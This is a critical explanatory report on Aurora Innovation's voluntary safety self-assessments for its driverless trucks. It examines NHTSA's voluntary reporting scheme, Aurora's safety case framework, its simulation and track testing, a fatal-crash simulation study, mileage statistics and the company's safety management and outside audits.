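# Aurora Innovation's safety reports and voluntary safety self-assessments

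## Voluntary safety reports, and Aurora's first three (2019–2022)

Aurora Innovation is an American company that develops self-driving systems, chiefly for heavy trucks. Chris Urmson, Sterling Anderson and Drew Bagnell founded it in 2017, and it began driverless freight runs in Texas in May 2025. Its product, the Aurora Driver, is an automated driving system (ADS), which is hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set limits. Since 2019 Aurora has published four editions of a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA), a public document in which a developer explains how it handles safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, invites developers to write these assessments but does not require or approve them.

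### What NHTSA asks for

The current invitation comes from NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, guidance published in September 2017. It replaced a 2016 policy that had asked for a "Safety Assessment Letter" on a longer list of topics. In *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the removal of privacy, registration and certification, and ethics from the list. Twelve "safety elements" remain. The right-hand column below gives NHTSA's estimate of the hours a developer needs to write up each one, from *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025).

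| Safety element | What it concerns | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | The engineering process for finding hazards and designing backups | 30 |
| Operational design domain (ODD) | The roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive | 25 |
| Object and event detection and response | Noticing and reacting to other road users, work zones, emergency vehicles | 45 |
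| Fallback | Reaching a minimal risk condition, such as a stop out of traffic, after a fault | 90 |
| Validation methods | Simulation, track tests and road tests | 90 |
| Human machine interface | Signals between the vehicle and the people in or around it | 25 |
| Vehicle cybersecurity | Protection against attack | 25 |
| Crashworthiness | Protection of people when a crash happens | 25 |
| Post-crash ADS behavior | What the system does after a crash, and its return to service | 25 |
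| Data recording | Logs good enough to reconstruct a crash | 90 |
| Consumer education and training | What staff, dealers and users need to know | 45 |
| Federal, state and local laws | How the design takes account of traffic law | 85 |

That makes 600 hours, or about $70,600 in labor, for a complete report, but a developer can do far less. For each element, NHTSA encourages the company to acknowledge either that it considered the element during development or that the element does not apply. The agency also hoped for "concise information" but expressly did not want a full account of the work behind it.

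NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* shows how little the agency expects of these reports. It works through one safety element, crashworthiness, for an invented vehicle with four seats and two large doors. Almost every item is a "summary" of something, such as crash simulation scenarios, testing benchmarks, or how the vehicle "seeks to mitigate injuries to pedestrians". A company could complete the template without reporting any test results.

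The scheme is also openly promotional. NHTSA's 2017 guidance lists public trust and acceptance among its aims, and describes the VSSA as a chance for companies to "showcase their approach to safety" without giving away intellectual property. Developers don't have to publish one before testing or deployment. The guidance also leaves a gap for trucking companies, since it covers the design of heavy trucks but not interstate trucking operations, which fall to a sister agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration.

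NHTSA links to each published VSSA from an index on its website. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency explains that it also uses the reports as a basis for research meetings with developers, and that states which require a permit for testing or deployment review the VSSA before issuing one. State permit review is probably the most practical use of these documents.

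In August 2026, the index on NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page listed 26 companies, with a notice that inclusion is not federal endorsement or approval. The list includes Aurora, Waymo, Kodiak and most of the other well-known companies. It also includes Apple, which gave up its car project in 2024, and Ike, a truck developer that another company bought in 2020. Below the list, NHTSA names nine companies whose links it removed because they no longer worked, including Uber, Argo AI, and the self-driving truck developers Starsky Robotics and TuSimple. A company's safety report may therefore disappear from public view when the company leaves the business. Tesla is on neither list, so the index gives no sign that it has ever filed a report.

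Unlike the VSSA, crash reporting is mandatory. Under its Standing General Order of 2021, NHTSA requires developers to report certain crashes involving automated driving. These reports barely overlap with the VSSA, which describes what a company does to prevent crashes.

### Aurora's editions of 2019 and 2021

Aurora (2019) released its first VSSA, *The New Era of Mobility*, on April 29, 2019. The company presented it as explaining to the general public why self-driving vehicles matter, how Aurora was building them and what people should expect. Freight was not yet the center of the business, and the company wrote that "you and your goods" would someday travel with the Aurora Driver.

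Aurora published the second edition in June 2021 and announced a Safety Advisory Board of seven outside experts who would comment on its approach to safety (Beuse, 2021, *Our updated safety report and first-ever Safety Advisory Board*). They included Jeff Runge, a former head of NHTSA, and Adrian Lund, a former president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. According to Creative Collaboration's news story *Aurora Innovation forms expert advisory board focused on driverless safety* (2021), the 55-page report covered lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light), virtual testing and the training of the vehicle operators who sit behind the wheel during tests. It also described a rule that any employee could "ground the fleet", or halt all test driving, at any time for safety reasons.

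### The safety case

Two months later Aurora published the idea it has organized its reports around since, the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Aurora's *An Overview of the Safety Case Framework* (2021) traces the method from the oil industry, where an official inquiry recommended it in 1990 after the Piper Alpha disaster, through defense, rail, medical devices and nuclear power. The UL 4600 standard brought it to autonomous vehicles in 2020.

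Aurora adopted it because the obvious alternative, counting miles, does not work before launch. Aurora (2021) cited a calculation by the research organization RAND that a fleet would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate its reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing fleets would take decades or centuries to drive that far. After any change to the software or hardware, it would also be unclear whether the earlier miles still counted.

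Aurora therefore starts from one claim and breaks it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with documents. One branch of its Safety Case Framework runs like this:

- **Top claim:** Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads.
- **Principle:** the company and its product are *continuously improving*. The other four principles are *proficient*, *fail-safe*, *resilient* and *trustworthy*.
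- **Sub-claim G3.1:** "Safety performance indicators are measured, analyzed, and used to monitor safety." Such an indicator is a metric, for instance the rate of hard braking, that the company watches for signs of rising risk.
- **Evidence:** test results, peer reviews, audits or assessments that bear on that sub-claim.

Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) divides the evidence into two kinds. Product evidence consists of specifications, test plans and results. Process evidence shows that people produced those documents with enough rigor and independence. For G3.1, the product evidence might be a log of hard-braking rates. The process evidence might be an audit confirming that engineers reviewed the log and acted on it, since even good rates would not support the claim if nobody read the log.

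Aurora uses the framework as a blueprint to build a separate safety case for each use. For example, claim G1.4.1.4.2 is that only qualified vehicle operators have access to the vehicles and their keys. This claim applies while a person sits behind the wheel. When the vehicles run without one, it no longer applies and other claims become relevant.

Aurora put the top four levels of claims online in August 2021, without the evidence beneath them. The company's own maxim is that "a claim without evidence is baseless", and by that standard outsiders could see how the argument was structured but could not judge whether it succeeded. Publishing the structure still had some value, because it committed Aurora to a list of things it would have to show, at least to itself, and gave critics specific claims to ask about. Aurora said at the time that no other company then operating in the industry had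 released a framework of this kind.

### The 2022 edition

Aurora's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* of December 2022, the third edition, is 62 pages long and has a chapter for each of the five principles. A table at the back matches each chapter to NHTSA's 12 elements. The fourth edition (Aurora, 2025) kept this arrangement. The most important addition is a pledge in the opening letter from Urmson, the chief executive, that Aurora would not launch its trucking product until the safety case for its first driverless operations was complete. At that point the company had completed a safety case only for driving with vehicle operators on board. Anyone could later hold Aurora to the pledge, but Aurora itself would decide when the case was complete.

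As of December 2022, Aurora's vehicles drove themselves on public roads in Pennsylvania, California and Texas, by day and night. They operated on roads with speed limits from 25 to 75 mph, through highway work zones, and in light to medium rain and snow. Heavy fog, heavy rain, ice or high wind could stop a test.

Other figures in the report are of a particular type:

- Aurora's own lidar detects and tracks objects 450 meters away, against around 200 meters for traditional designs.
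- The Aurora Driver performed over 2 million unprotected left turns (turns across oncoming traffic without a green arrow) in simulation before it attempted one on a road.
- Newly hired operators must score at least 80% on every quiz and written evaluation.

These figures describe equipment and effort. The report contains no crash rate, total miles driven or count of the times an operator had to take over. Aurora says the extra 250 meters of lidar range gives nearly 8.5 seconds of additional warning "at highway speeds". That is right for a truck doing about 65 mph, but at the 75 mph upper limit the additional warning is 7.5 seconds.

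Aurora's evidence for sub-claim G3.1 was still at an early stage. In the chapter on continuous improvement, Aurora lists the kinds of data it might use, such as system faults, reaction times and distance from other road users, but gives no values or thresholds. Sixteen months after publishing the claim, it writes that it was still developing metrics that "could become" safety performance indicators for driverless operations.

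The report gives three pages to the system that must detect a fault and bring the truck to a safe stop, and six to vehicle operators, covering their hiring, training, phone rules and dashboard lights. That balance fairly reflects the company's position in 2022, when it still handled faults by alerting the person behind the wheel.

Aurora's entry on crashworthiness, the element NHTSA chose for its template, has a few paragraphs on its partnerships with established manufacturers and a statement that the vehicles meet or exceed federal standards. It does not cover crash simulations or injuries to pedestrians. Some brevity is reasonable because Aurora does not build trucks, but the entry falls short of even the summaries in the template.

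Aurora wrote less about its Safety Advisory Board in 2022 than in 2021. It had announced the board alongside the second edition, but the third gives it only a sentence and a footnote, without naming its members or describing its advice. The grounding rule also reads differently. According to the 2021 news story, all employees could ground the fleet. Under the 2022 text, anyone may *request* a halt, and a designated response team decides. The practice may not have changed, but readers can only compare the two descriptions, because Aurora does not mark its revisions between editions.

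### The case against voluntary reports

The best-known criticism of the VSSA followed a crash on March 18, 2018, in which a test car from Uber's self-driving unit, Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, partly blamed the unit's inadequate safety culture and also pointed to the lack of any requirement to manage risk in such testing. NTSB (2019) recommended that NHTSA require every developer that tests on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment (H-19-47). It also recommended that NHTSA continually evaluate those reports and determine whether they include appropriate safeguards, such as monitoring of the vehicle operator (H-19-48).

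The NTSB objected to both the number of reports and their quality. NWA Online (2019) reported that only 16 companies had filed one by November 2019, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* put the figures at 23 and 66 by the following year. In that article, the NTSB's Ensar Becic said that some reports were "quite detailed and technical" while "some are marketing brochures". Becic's more basic complaint was that the 12 elements come with no metrics, so a company cannot tell from the guidance whether it has met the goals.

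In its first public response, reported in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), NHTSA promised a careful review and noted that every vehicle then on the road needed a fully attentive operator. That reassurance no longer applies to driverless trucks. NHTSA (2020) gave the NTSB a fuller answer in March 2020, saying that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information from a safety perspective, and that voluntary disclosure was "the best and quickest way" to transparency and safety.

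The argument about consensus has some force against H-19-48, since a regulator needs a standard to grade reports against. It is weaker against H-19-47, because NHTSA could require every developer to publish reports without first agreeing on how to grade them. Comparable reports might well have helped a consensus to form, but a requirement with no standard behind it could just as easily have produced more reports that read like brochures.

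The exchange resumed when NHTSA sought to renew the scheme in late 2024. Jennifer Homendy, by then chair of the NTSB, supported the renewal but called it "insufficient" on its own. Two IIHS researchers objected more specifically that the VSSA does not call for a company to explain how it will share the information that independent evaluators need to "validate or contradict safety claims". They wanted developers to state where they would publish data on crashes and exposure (chiefly miles driven) beyond what the Standing General Order and California already require. This seems the more useful of the two proposals, because it would let outsiders calculate the rates that Aurora's 2022 edition lacks. NHTSA replied to both that changes to the 2017 guidance were outside the scope of a renewal.

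The same notice suggests that NHTSA did not follow the reports closely. The agency counted 59 developers, 27 of which had published a VSSA, and wrote that it was not aware of any that had updated the full document. But Aurora had issued three editions by then, and Uber had also filed an update in August 2020, promising to make more safety information public (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*).

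Aurora is connected to this dispute because it later bought the Uber unit that the NTSB had investigated. Nat Beuse, who ran safety at Aurora, had led the safety team at Uber ATG and, before that, the NHTSA research office that now handles the VSSA paperwork. In *Testimony of Nat Beuse* (Beuse, 2022), he presented the industry's alternative to a House subcommittee. He said that Aurora supported self-certification, the American system in which manufacturers themselves declare that their vehicles meet federal standards, and that companies should use a safety case to decide whether they were safe. Aurora therefore accepts the demand for a rigorous argument but disagrees with the NTSB about who should judge it.

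### Where the rules stand

NHTSA has been considering a binding alternative since at least November 2020, when it signed a rulemaking notice, *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). In 2022 Beuse still listed it among the open proceedings that needed to move forward quickly. In early 2025 the agency said it was still researching ways to evaluate these vehicles "effectively and objectively", much as it had five years before. The White House budget office has cleared the voluntary scheme until April 30, 2028.

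In August 2026, the NTSB still described the self-assessments as having "a very limited benefit" on its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* page. It also noted there that no federal requirement for managing safety risk applies to the testing of automated vehicles. In April 2024, the board had closed its recommendation that Uber ATG complete a safety management system, but by August 2026 it had not marked either of the two recommendations to NHTSA as closed.

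Aurora also wants federal rules. In a post entitled *Driverless, Not Ruleless*, published on January 20, 2026, it called 2026 "the Year for Federal AV Standards". This fits its earlier position. In 2022, Beuse asked Congress for performance-based federal rules and for confirmation that the federal government, rather than the states, regulates vehicle design. His proposal left each company to certify its own vehicles.

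## How the 2025 report describes testing and validation

Aurora published its fourth VSSA, the 75-page *Driverless Safety Report 2025*, in March 2025, weeks before the first driverless runs. In it, the company describes itself as "on the verge of closing" the safety case for its first driverless route. The report describes testing in the order Aurora does the work. Engineers define where the trucks will drive, look for what could go wrong there, and then test.

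### The declared operating conditions

Aurora describes its ODD in two places. One is a general list covering operations "at launch and as we progress" during 2025. It includes public roads in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, including roads with dense urban traffic. Aurora kept the speed limits, day and night driving, highway work zones and "light to medium rain" from the 2022 list but dropped snow.

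Five pages after the general list, the report gives the limits on driverless operation at launch. The trucks could run without a person on board in sustained winds up to 25 mph and gusts up to 35 mph. Aurora planned to expand the ODD later in 2025 to "include driverless operations in inclement weather as well". Together, the two passages mean that at launch the trucks could drive in rain with a vehicle operator on board but not without one. Aurora also wrote that the system would operate up to 24 hours a day, but driverless runs at night began only after launch, as Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Begins Nighttime Driverless Truck Runs Between Dallas and Houston* reported.

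The launch lane connects a terminal south of Dallas with one north of Houston. Aurora also hauled freight autonomously between Fort Worth and El Paso and between El Paso and Phoenix, but those routes were not part of the driverless launch. The trucks cruise at 65 mph and go up to 75 mph only when necessary, such as to merge or overtake.

Software enforces these limits by blocking autonomous driving outside the ODD and restricting routes by road type, speed and traffic controls. If conditions arise that the restrictions don't cover, such as a sudden loss of visibility, the truck slows down or pulls over and alerts a remote assistance specialist, who can advise the system but cannot drive the truck.

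### From hazards to requirements

Aurora carries out a hazard analysis for the operational design domain (ODD). A hazard is a potential source of harm at the level of the whole vehicle, such as a truck leaving its lane. Engineers trace hazards to their causes, which may be weak design, inadequate performance, misuse or faults. They then write safety requirements to prevent the hazards or reduce the risk, and test the system against those requirements.

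Two international standards cover different causes of harm. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns harm caused by malfunctions, such as a dead camera. Here Aurora considers electrical, mechanical, calibration and other failures. Its engineers estimate the risk if a vehicle function, such as braking, goes wrong in normal use, and derive safety goals from the result. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns harm that occurs although every part works as designed, such as when low sun blinds a camera.

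Aurora describes its processes as "drawing from" these standards, which is a weaker claim than saying they conform. It also says it has "internally assessed" its conformance to a number of voluntary industry standards and best practices. The report has no worked example that traces a hazard through a safety goal to a test result, so readers learn the order of the steps but cannot tell how strict any of them is.

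Aurora calls its version of SOTIF the Behavior Safety (BeSafe) Analysis Framework. Engineers sort scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system can handle them safely:

| Area | Kind of scenario | Aurora's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known and safe | A disabled vehicle on the shoulder, which the trucks pass every day |
| 2 | Known and unsafe | Icy roads, on which Aurora does not deploy the trucks |
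| 3 | Unknown and unsafe | An oversized load such as a windmill blade, if no developer had ever considered one |
| 4 | Unknown and safe | A helicopter landing on the highway |

The goal is to shrink area 3. Analysis, brainstorming, simulation, and track and road tests reveal dangers that nobody had considered, and these move to area 2. Engineers then either improve the system until it can handle these dangers or keep the trucks away from them, as they do with ice.

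The example for area 3 has to be hypothetical, because a danger is no longer unknown once someone can describe it. Aurora adds that its trucks have met oversized loads and can respond to them. Their response to a helicopter is less certain. Aurora did not train the system to detect aircraft and only "anticipate[s]" that it would track the object and steer around it, so calling this scenario "safe" is a prediction until someone tests it.

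Aurora calls area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, the core challenge and accepts that it contributes to the remaining risk. Its diagrams show the area getting smaller but have no scale. Nobody can count unknown scenarios directly, but a developer can measure how often testing turns up a new one. Aurora does not publish this rate, though a steady decline over many miles of varied driving would be some evidence that few dangerous scenarios remained undiscovered.

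### Virtual tests

Aurora drives the vast majority of its miles in simulation, because the most dangerous situations are rare on the road and unsafe to stage there. It turns common events from its own driving into simulations and adds many variations for rarer events. For events its trucks have never encountered, it builds scenarios from NHTSA's catalog of the situations that precede police-reported crashes.

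The 2025 report describes three types of test. Perception tests check whether the software can detect and identify what the sensors recorded. When a truck meets debris in its lane, for example, specialists label the object in the footage and mark whether it was moving. Engineers can then check whether each new version of the software detects it. Road-based tests compare the system's planned movements with those of expert drivers, such as the point at which each would start a right turn. Synthetic tests place the software in an invented scene that engineers can vary.

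Aurora has criteria for passing simulations. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Beuse, 2024), a slide presentation for the MIT Mobility Forum, shows a "passing" simulation in which a vehicle is stopped in the truck's lane. A red box marks the minimum response Aurora expected, and a blue truck marks the actual response. Other versions of the simulation move the stopped vehicle, add cones or traffic alongside, or change the curve of the road.

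Urmson (2023) told a House subcommittee that Aurora was creating tens of thousands of tests for rare events and imminent collisions. When another driver made a collision inevitable, the system was supposed to reduce the harm, so a simulation that ends in a crash can presumably count as a pass. This is reasonable, but outsiders could learn little from a pass rate without also knowing the thresholds, and the 2025 report gives neither.

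Aurora also does not say whether it keeps some scenarios out of training for a final test. It calls NHTSA's catalog a core element of validation and writes that it is training the system on thousands of variations guided by the same catalog. Keeping training and test scenarios separate matters because machine-learning systems usually do better on cases that resemble their training than on new ones.

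### Track and road tests

Aurora uses closed tracks to stage events that are rare on highways, and its main example is a person lying in the road. A chart sorts pedestrian encounters by posture (standing, crouching or lying) and position (off the road, near a vehicle on the shoulder, or in the lane). People in lower postures are harder to see and are encountered less often, and a label marks the cases Aurora has never observed on public roads. On the track, Aurora collects data on pedestrians lying parallel, perpendicular and diagonal to the lane, and uses it to train the system.

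Outsiders have seen some of this work. Dayton Daily News (2024) reported that trucks on Aurora's track avoided mock obstacles, including pedestrians, a blown tire and a horse, and spotted them from more than a quarter of a mile away (about 400 meters). This is broadly in line with the 450 meters Aurora claims for its lidar. This demonstration shows that the system can avoid a pedestrian, but not how often it fails to. The 2025 report doesn't give the number of track runs or failures either.

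Aurora wants to observe how other drivers behave around its trucks on public roads, such as whether they understand that a truck is about to merge. Vehicle operators flag useful events, and software flags others. When an operator takes control, engineers may replay the event in simulation to find out what the truck would have done otherwise.

Replaying a takeover in simulation is a sensible way to learn from it without waiting for a crash. But the simulated truck moves differently from the real one, and other drivers might have reacted differently to it, so the result depends on how well the simulator models their reactions.

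Replays can also affect the performance figures. Aurora's *Second Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023) reported an "Autonomy Performance Indicator" of 97%, the share of miles on the launch lane that required no help from a person at the truck. Miles on which someone did help still count toward it if Aurora's analysis, including simulation, finds the help was unnecessary. Aurora also reported zero safety-critical interventions in more than 100,000 miles on the lane that year.

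The 2025 report contains no such figures and no rate of disengagements (the times an operator or the system ended autonomous driving). Urmson's defense is that disengagements and miles driven do not necessarily show that a vehicle is safe in a particular setting. He has a point, since operators take over more often when they are cautious and less often on easy roads. But Aurora considered the figures informative enough to give to its shareholders in 2023, and it could have published them in 2025 with the same explanation.

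### The fatal-crash study

The 2025 report repeats a result that has recurred in Aurora's publications since August 2023. Aurora examined 32 fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022. In 29 of them, the Aurora Driver "could have been operating the initiating vehicle", meaning the vehicle that set off the crash. Aurora recreated the crashes in simulation and concluded that its system would have prevented all 29. The 2025 report leaves out the original total of 32.

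Aurora has described the method only in outline. Aurora (2023) said on its earnings call that it had worked from the available accident reports. In *Preventing fatal collisions*, Beuse (2023) wrote that the team also varied details such as the vehicles' speeds and positions and saw "consistently strong performance", but gave no numbers for these variations.

On the earnings call, Aurora used the example of a crash on Interstate 45 that killed two people. A driver suspected of texting crossed into oncoming traffic and hit another vehicle head-on, and a tractor-trailer then swerved but struck the wrong-way car. In the simulation, the Aurora truck changes lanes when it detects the wrong-way car, slows from 65 mph as the two other vehicles are about to collide, and stops before it reaches the wreckage.

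The truck did not set off this crash, so either the example is not one of the 29 or Aurora uses "initiating" more loosely than usual. Axios' *How Dallas became the proving ground for autonomous trucks* (2023) described the 29 as the crashes "relevant" to Aurora's commercial operations, which is a different criterion. A list of the crashes would settle the matter, but Aurora has not published one.

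The head-on collision also still happens in the simulation, because the Aurora truck avoids only the second impact. Whether avoiding it would have saved anyone depends on which impact was fatal. Ossa Fisher, Aurora's president, nevertheless told a trucking conference that because of the 29 avoided crashes "all those people would be alive and here today", according to Transport Topics' *Autonomous Trucks Could Create Safer Roads, Better Jobs* (2023). Aurora's 2026 web page *Making roads safer with autonomy* states more cautiously that the system "could have avoided" fatal crashes.

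A perfect score on 29 cases still leaves considerable room for failure. If the 29 were a random sample of such crashes and the simulation were exact, a system that fails in a share *p* of these crashes would have a (1 − *p*)^29 chance of passing all 29. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.098, so the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a system that would fail to prevent almost one in ten such crashes.

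Neither assumption is safe, because the crashes come from one route over five years and accident reports rarely record exactly how each vehicle moved. When Aurora repeated the exercise for California, it added a disclaimer that "details may differ between the original collision and the simulated scenario". The 2025 report has no similar disclaimer beside the Texas result.

The 29 do not include crashes that other drivers start, although driverless trucks will encounter them. The California study, Aurora's *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (2024), partly fills this gap. It simulated 14 fatal crashes on Interstate 5 in Sacramento County, with Aurora's system sometimes in the vehicle that initiated the crash and sometimes in one that had to react. It concluded that the system "would not have caused" any of them. This is a weaker claim than saying the system would have prevented them, because a truck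 can be in a fatal crash without causing it.

A larger problem is that the study starts from crashes that human drivers had. A computer does not text or fall asleep, so it would probably avoid many of these, but it may also crash in situations that a person would handle easily. If human-driven trucks have fatal crashes at a rate *r*, and an automated system prevents a share *a* of them but adds new ones at a rate *n*, its overall rate is *r*(1 − *a*) + *n*. The study provides some evidence about *a* but none about *n*. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies vehicle automation, told the Dayton Daily News that the trucks' computers will inevitably make errors, and that their performance on real roads depends on the quality of the safety engineering.

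### How many miles would be enough

Road testing provides evidence about new kinds of crash because its results include crashes of every kind, but it requires a great many miles, as RAND calculated. If fatal crashes occur independently at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without one is e^(−*rm*). That chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 3 divided by *r*. A fleet that drives this far without a fatal crash has shown, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below *r*.

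Aurora's own publications give a rough value for *r*. The company puts fatal crashes involving large trucks at more than 5,000 a year in the United States, and a footnote to Urmson's testimony puts truck mileage at 300 billion. This gives about 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 180 million miles without a fatal crash, or 200 million if the rate were 1.5. The main text of the testimony gives a lower mileage figure, 195 billion, which would reduce the requirement to about 120 million. Interstates are safer per mile than most roads, so a fair comparison for a highway route would probably require more miles. Showing that the trucks are twice as safe as human drivers, rather than equally safe, would take twice the distance.

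*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora had driven 440,000 miles as of June 2026. These must be driverless miles, since the company had covered about three million supervised autonomous miles before its driverless launch, according to Dallas Innovates' *In U.S. First, Aurora Launches Fully Driverless Trucking Deliveries*. The figure is also consistent with the 250,000 driverless miles that Aurora announced for January in its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026).

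That is about 0.2% of 200 million miles. At a rate of 1.5 per 100 million miles, human-driven trucks would have less than a 1% chance of a fatal crash over the same distance. The absence of a fatal crash in Aurora's driverless miles would therefore be almost no evidence of whether its trucks have fatal crashes less often.

The gap could close quickly if the fleet grows. Paxton expects production of Aurora's new trucks to rise to 1,000 in 2027, and 1,000 trucks driving 200,000 miles each would cover the distance in a year. But by then the trucks would be in wide use, and the public would have been exposed to the risk while the evidence was being gathered. Less serious crashes can provide evidence sooner. Urmson's figure of about 500,000 truck crashes a year equals one per 600,000 miles, so 1.8 million miles without any crash, including those caused by other drivers, would show a rate below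 the national average.

Aurora argues that road miles alone could never cover the rare events that matter most, but that simulation and track tests can. This is a good reply to anyone who would require 200 million driverless miles before launch, but the argument depends on how closely the simulator matches reality. Aurora could test that by running the same scenarios on a track and in simulation and publishing the differences. It writes that track tests "ground our simulated scenarios with real-world data", but gives no measure of the simulator's accuracy.

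Simulation accuracy matters most for the sensors. Aurora was still developing "highly realistic sensor simulations" in March 2025, and most of its perception tests used real recordings. Recordings are a strong test of whether the software can detect things that Aurora's trucks have already encountered. Aurora had no recordings of the rarest events, so it had to rely on scenes staged at the track or on simulated sensors.

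## Safety management, the decision to launch, and the record since (2025–2026)

Aurora's Safety Review Board decides whether to launch. Its members are senior leaders from software, hardware, operations and other parts of the company. The board works within a safety management system (SMS), a company-wide set of policies, risk reviews, audits and training that Aurora adapted from aviation.

### How Aurora manages risk

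In the 2025 report, Aurora divides its SMS into the four pillars that aviation uses:

- **Safety policy** settles who answers for what. Urmson, as chief executive, is the "Accountable Executive" for safety. Each member of the Safety Review Board is a "process owner", responsible for the risks that arise in one part of the company and for fixing them.
- **Safety risk management** covers when staff must carry out a risk assessment, how they score the risk and who then owns it.
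- **Safety assurance** consists of the checks on whether all this works, such as investigations, internal audits, staff surveys and safety performance indicators.
- **Safety promotion** is mostly training, for new hires and then at intervals for everyone.

Employees, contractors and vendors can file a safety concern report. Aurora's safety staff then look for the root cause and assign any corrective work. The company promises not to discipline anyone for submitting a report. It doesn't publish how many reports it receives or how long it takes to resolve them. Resolution times would be informative, but the number of reports alone would be hard to interpret, since a rise could mean more hazards or more willingness to report them.

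The grounding policy has changed again since 2022. Employees may now "report issues for potential grounding of the fleet" if they believe there is an unreasonable risk. Aurora describes the policy as covering its "fleet of test vehicles" and does not say whether it also applies to trucks that haul freight with nobody on board to notice a problem first.

Aurora's published description of its safety performance indicators has changed little. The company now says the indicators support numerous claims in its safety case, but it still lists only data it "may utilize" and gives no values or thresholds. Its example is again hard braking, which it would investigate if the data departed from "historical expectations". A fleet that has just gone driverless has no history of driverless operation, so its early baseline must come largely from supervised driving.

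### From a test to a closed claim

Aurora does not publish an example of a requirement passing through its release process. A hypothetical requirement is that the truck must detect a stopped vehicle in its lane from a given distance.

1. Aurora assigns the related safety claim to a team, which gathers the evidence. Aurora (2022) explained in a post on the life cycle of a safety case that the team must also show how each piece of evidence supports the claim.
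2. If the truck passes the test, the team adds the result to the evidence. Aurora assesses whether the evidence is sufficient and, if so, closes the claim.
3. If the truck fails, the failure becomes a risk with a named owner. Engineers might resolve it by improving the software and testing again, or mitigate it by restricting where the truck drives. Otherwise, the Safety Review Board can accept the risk.
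4. The board examines the outstanding risks together in what Aurora calls a Global Risk Review. It can then approve the planned operation, attach restrictions or postpone it.

A closed safety case can therefore include requirements that the truck failed. This is normal, since every complex machine carries some risk that its makers have accepted. But the number and severity of the risks Aurora has accepted are among the most useful things it could disclose, and it discloses neither. Aurora also says that its release process takes account of business and legal risks, but it does not explain how the board weighs them against safety.

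The board members who accept these risks also run the departments that would bear the consequences of a delay. This arrangement is defensible because they have the authority and money to fix problems. Aurora's rules also require a completed safety case before driverless operation, whatever the schedule, but the same board members decide whether that requirement has been met.

In 2022, Aurora said its safety case for driving with a vehicle operator on board had about 200 claims, and its driverless one had almost 500. A third version, for driverless trucks that customers own and operate, had about 550.

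### What happens when a tire blows out

Aurora uses a tire blowout to illustrate its Fault Management System, the software that monitors the truck's health. When a health check fails, the system assesses how severe the fault is, checks what still works and selects a predetermined response. If the truck cannot safely continue, its motion planner plots a path to a minimal risk condition.

Where possible, the truck leaves the highway and stops at a "preferred pullover" on a frontage road. Otherwise it may have to use the shoulder. Some faults clear on their own, and a remote assistance specialist can then let the truck resume its trip, but others, such as a blown tire, need a repair crew.

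Aurora duplicates the steering, braking, power, communication and computing systems so that a backup can take over if one fails. Duplication helps less with a tire blowout, because the difficulty is controlling a damaged truck at highway speed. Losing a front tire is especially dangerous because it can pull the truck sideways, but Aurora does not distinguish between front and rear tires. Its example explains the intended response well but gives no evidence that the response works. Aurora does not report how quickly the system detects a blowout or how often the truck stayed in its lane during tests.

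### Outside checks

Aurora's standing source of outside advice is its Safety Advisory Board, which had seven members when it began in 2021 and five in the 2025 report. Adrian Lund chairs it, and Karen Rasmussen, who heads an association for independent trucking companies, is vice chair. The others are Jeff Runge, a former head of NHTSA, and two aviation safety specialists, Dave Carbaugh and George Snyder. None of the biographies in the report mentions expertise in software or machine learning.

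The board meets with Aurora monthly, and its members have ridden in the trucks. Aurora writes only that members "offer an external perspective". It gives them no power to stop a launch and does not publish their advice. FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut* overstates the board's role by describing it as "additional oversight".

Aurora has also paid for two outside reviews. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited the SMS in 2024. In June 2026, Edge Case, which advises developers on the safety of autonomous systems, announced a review of the safety case.

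| | TÜV SÜD, 2024 | Edge Case, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The SMS | The safety case |
| Duration | Two months | Three months |
| Yardstick | Guidance on SMS from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group | NHTSA's safety elements, UL 4600, ISO 26262 and other industry guidance |
| Method | Documents, plus interviews with Urmson, safety leaders and randomly chosen employees | The structure of the whole case, plus a sample of claims |
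| Main conclusion | Aurora "has consistently implemented" the guidance | The case is well structured, in line with best practice and actively maintained |

An SMS audit examines how a company makes decisions about safety, not how well its trucks drive. A company with excellent procedures could still have software that misses a pedestrian. The full title of the AVSC document, which Aurora gave in its press release on the audit, limits it to "Testing and Evaluation". The auditors were therefore applying guidance for the test phase, written by a consortium whose standards work Aurora actively takes part in.

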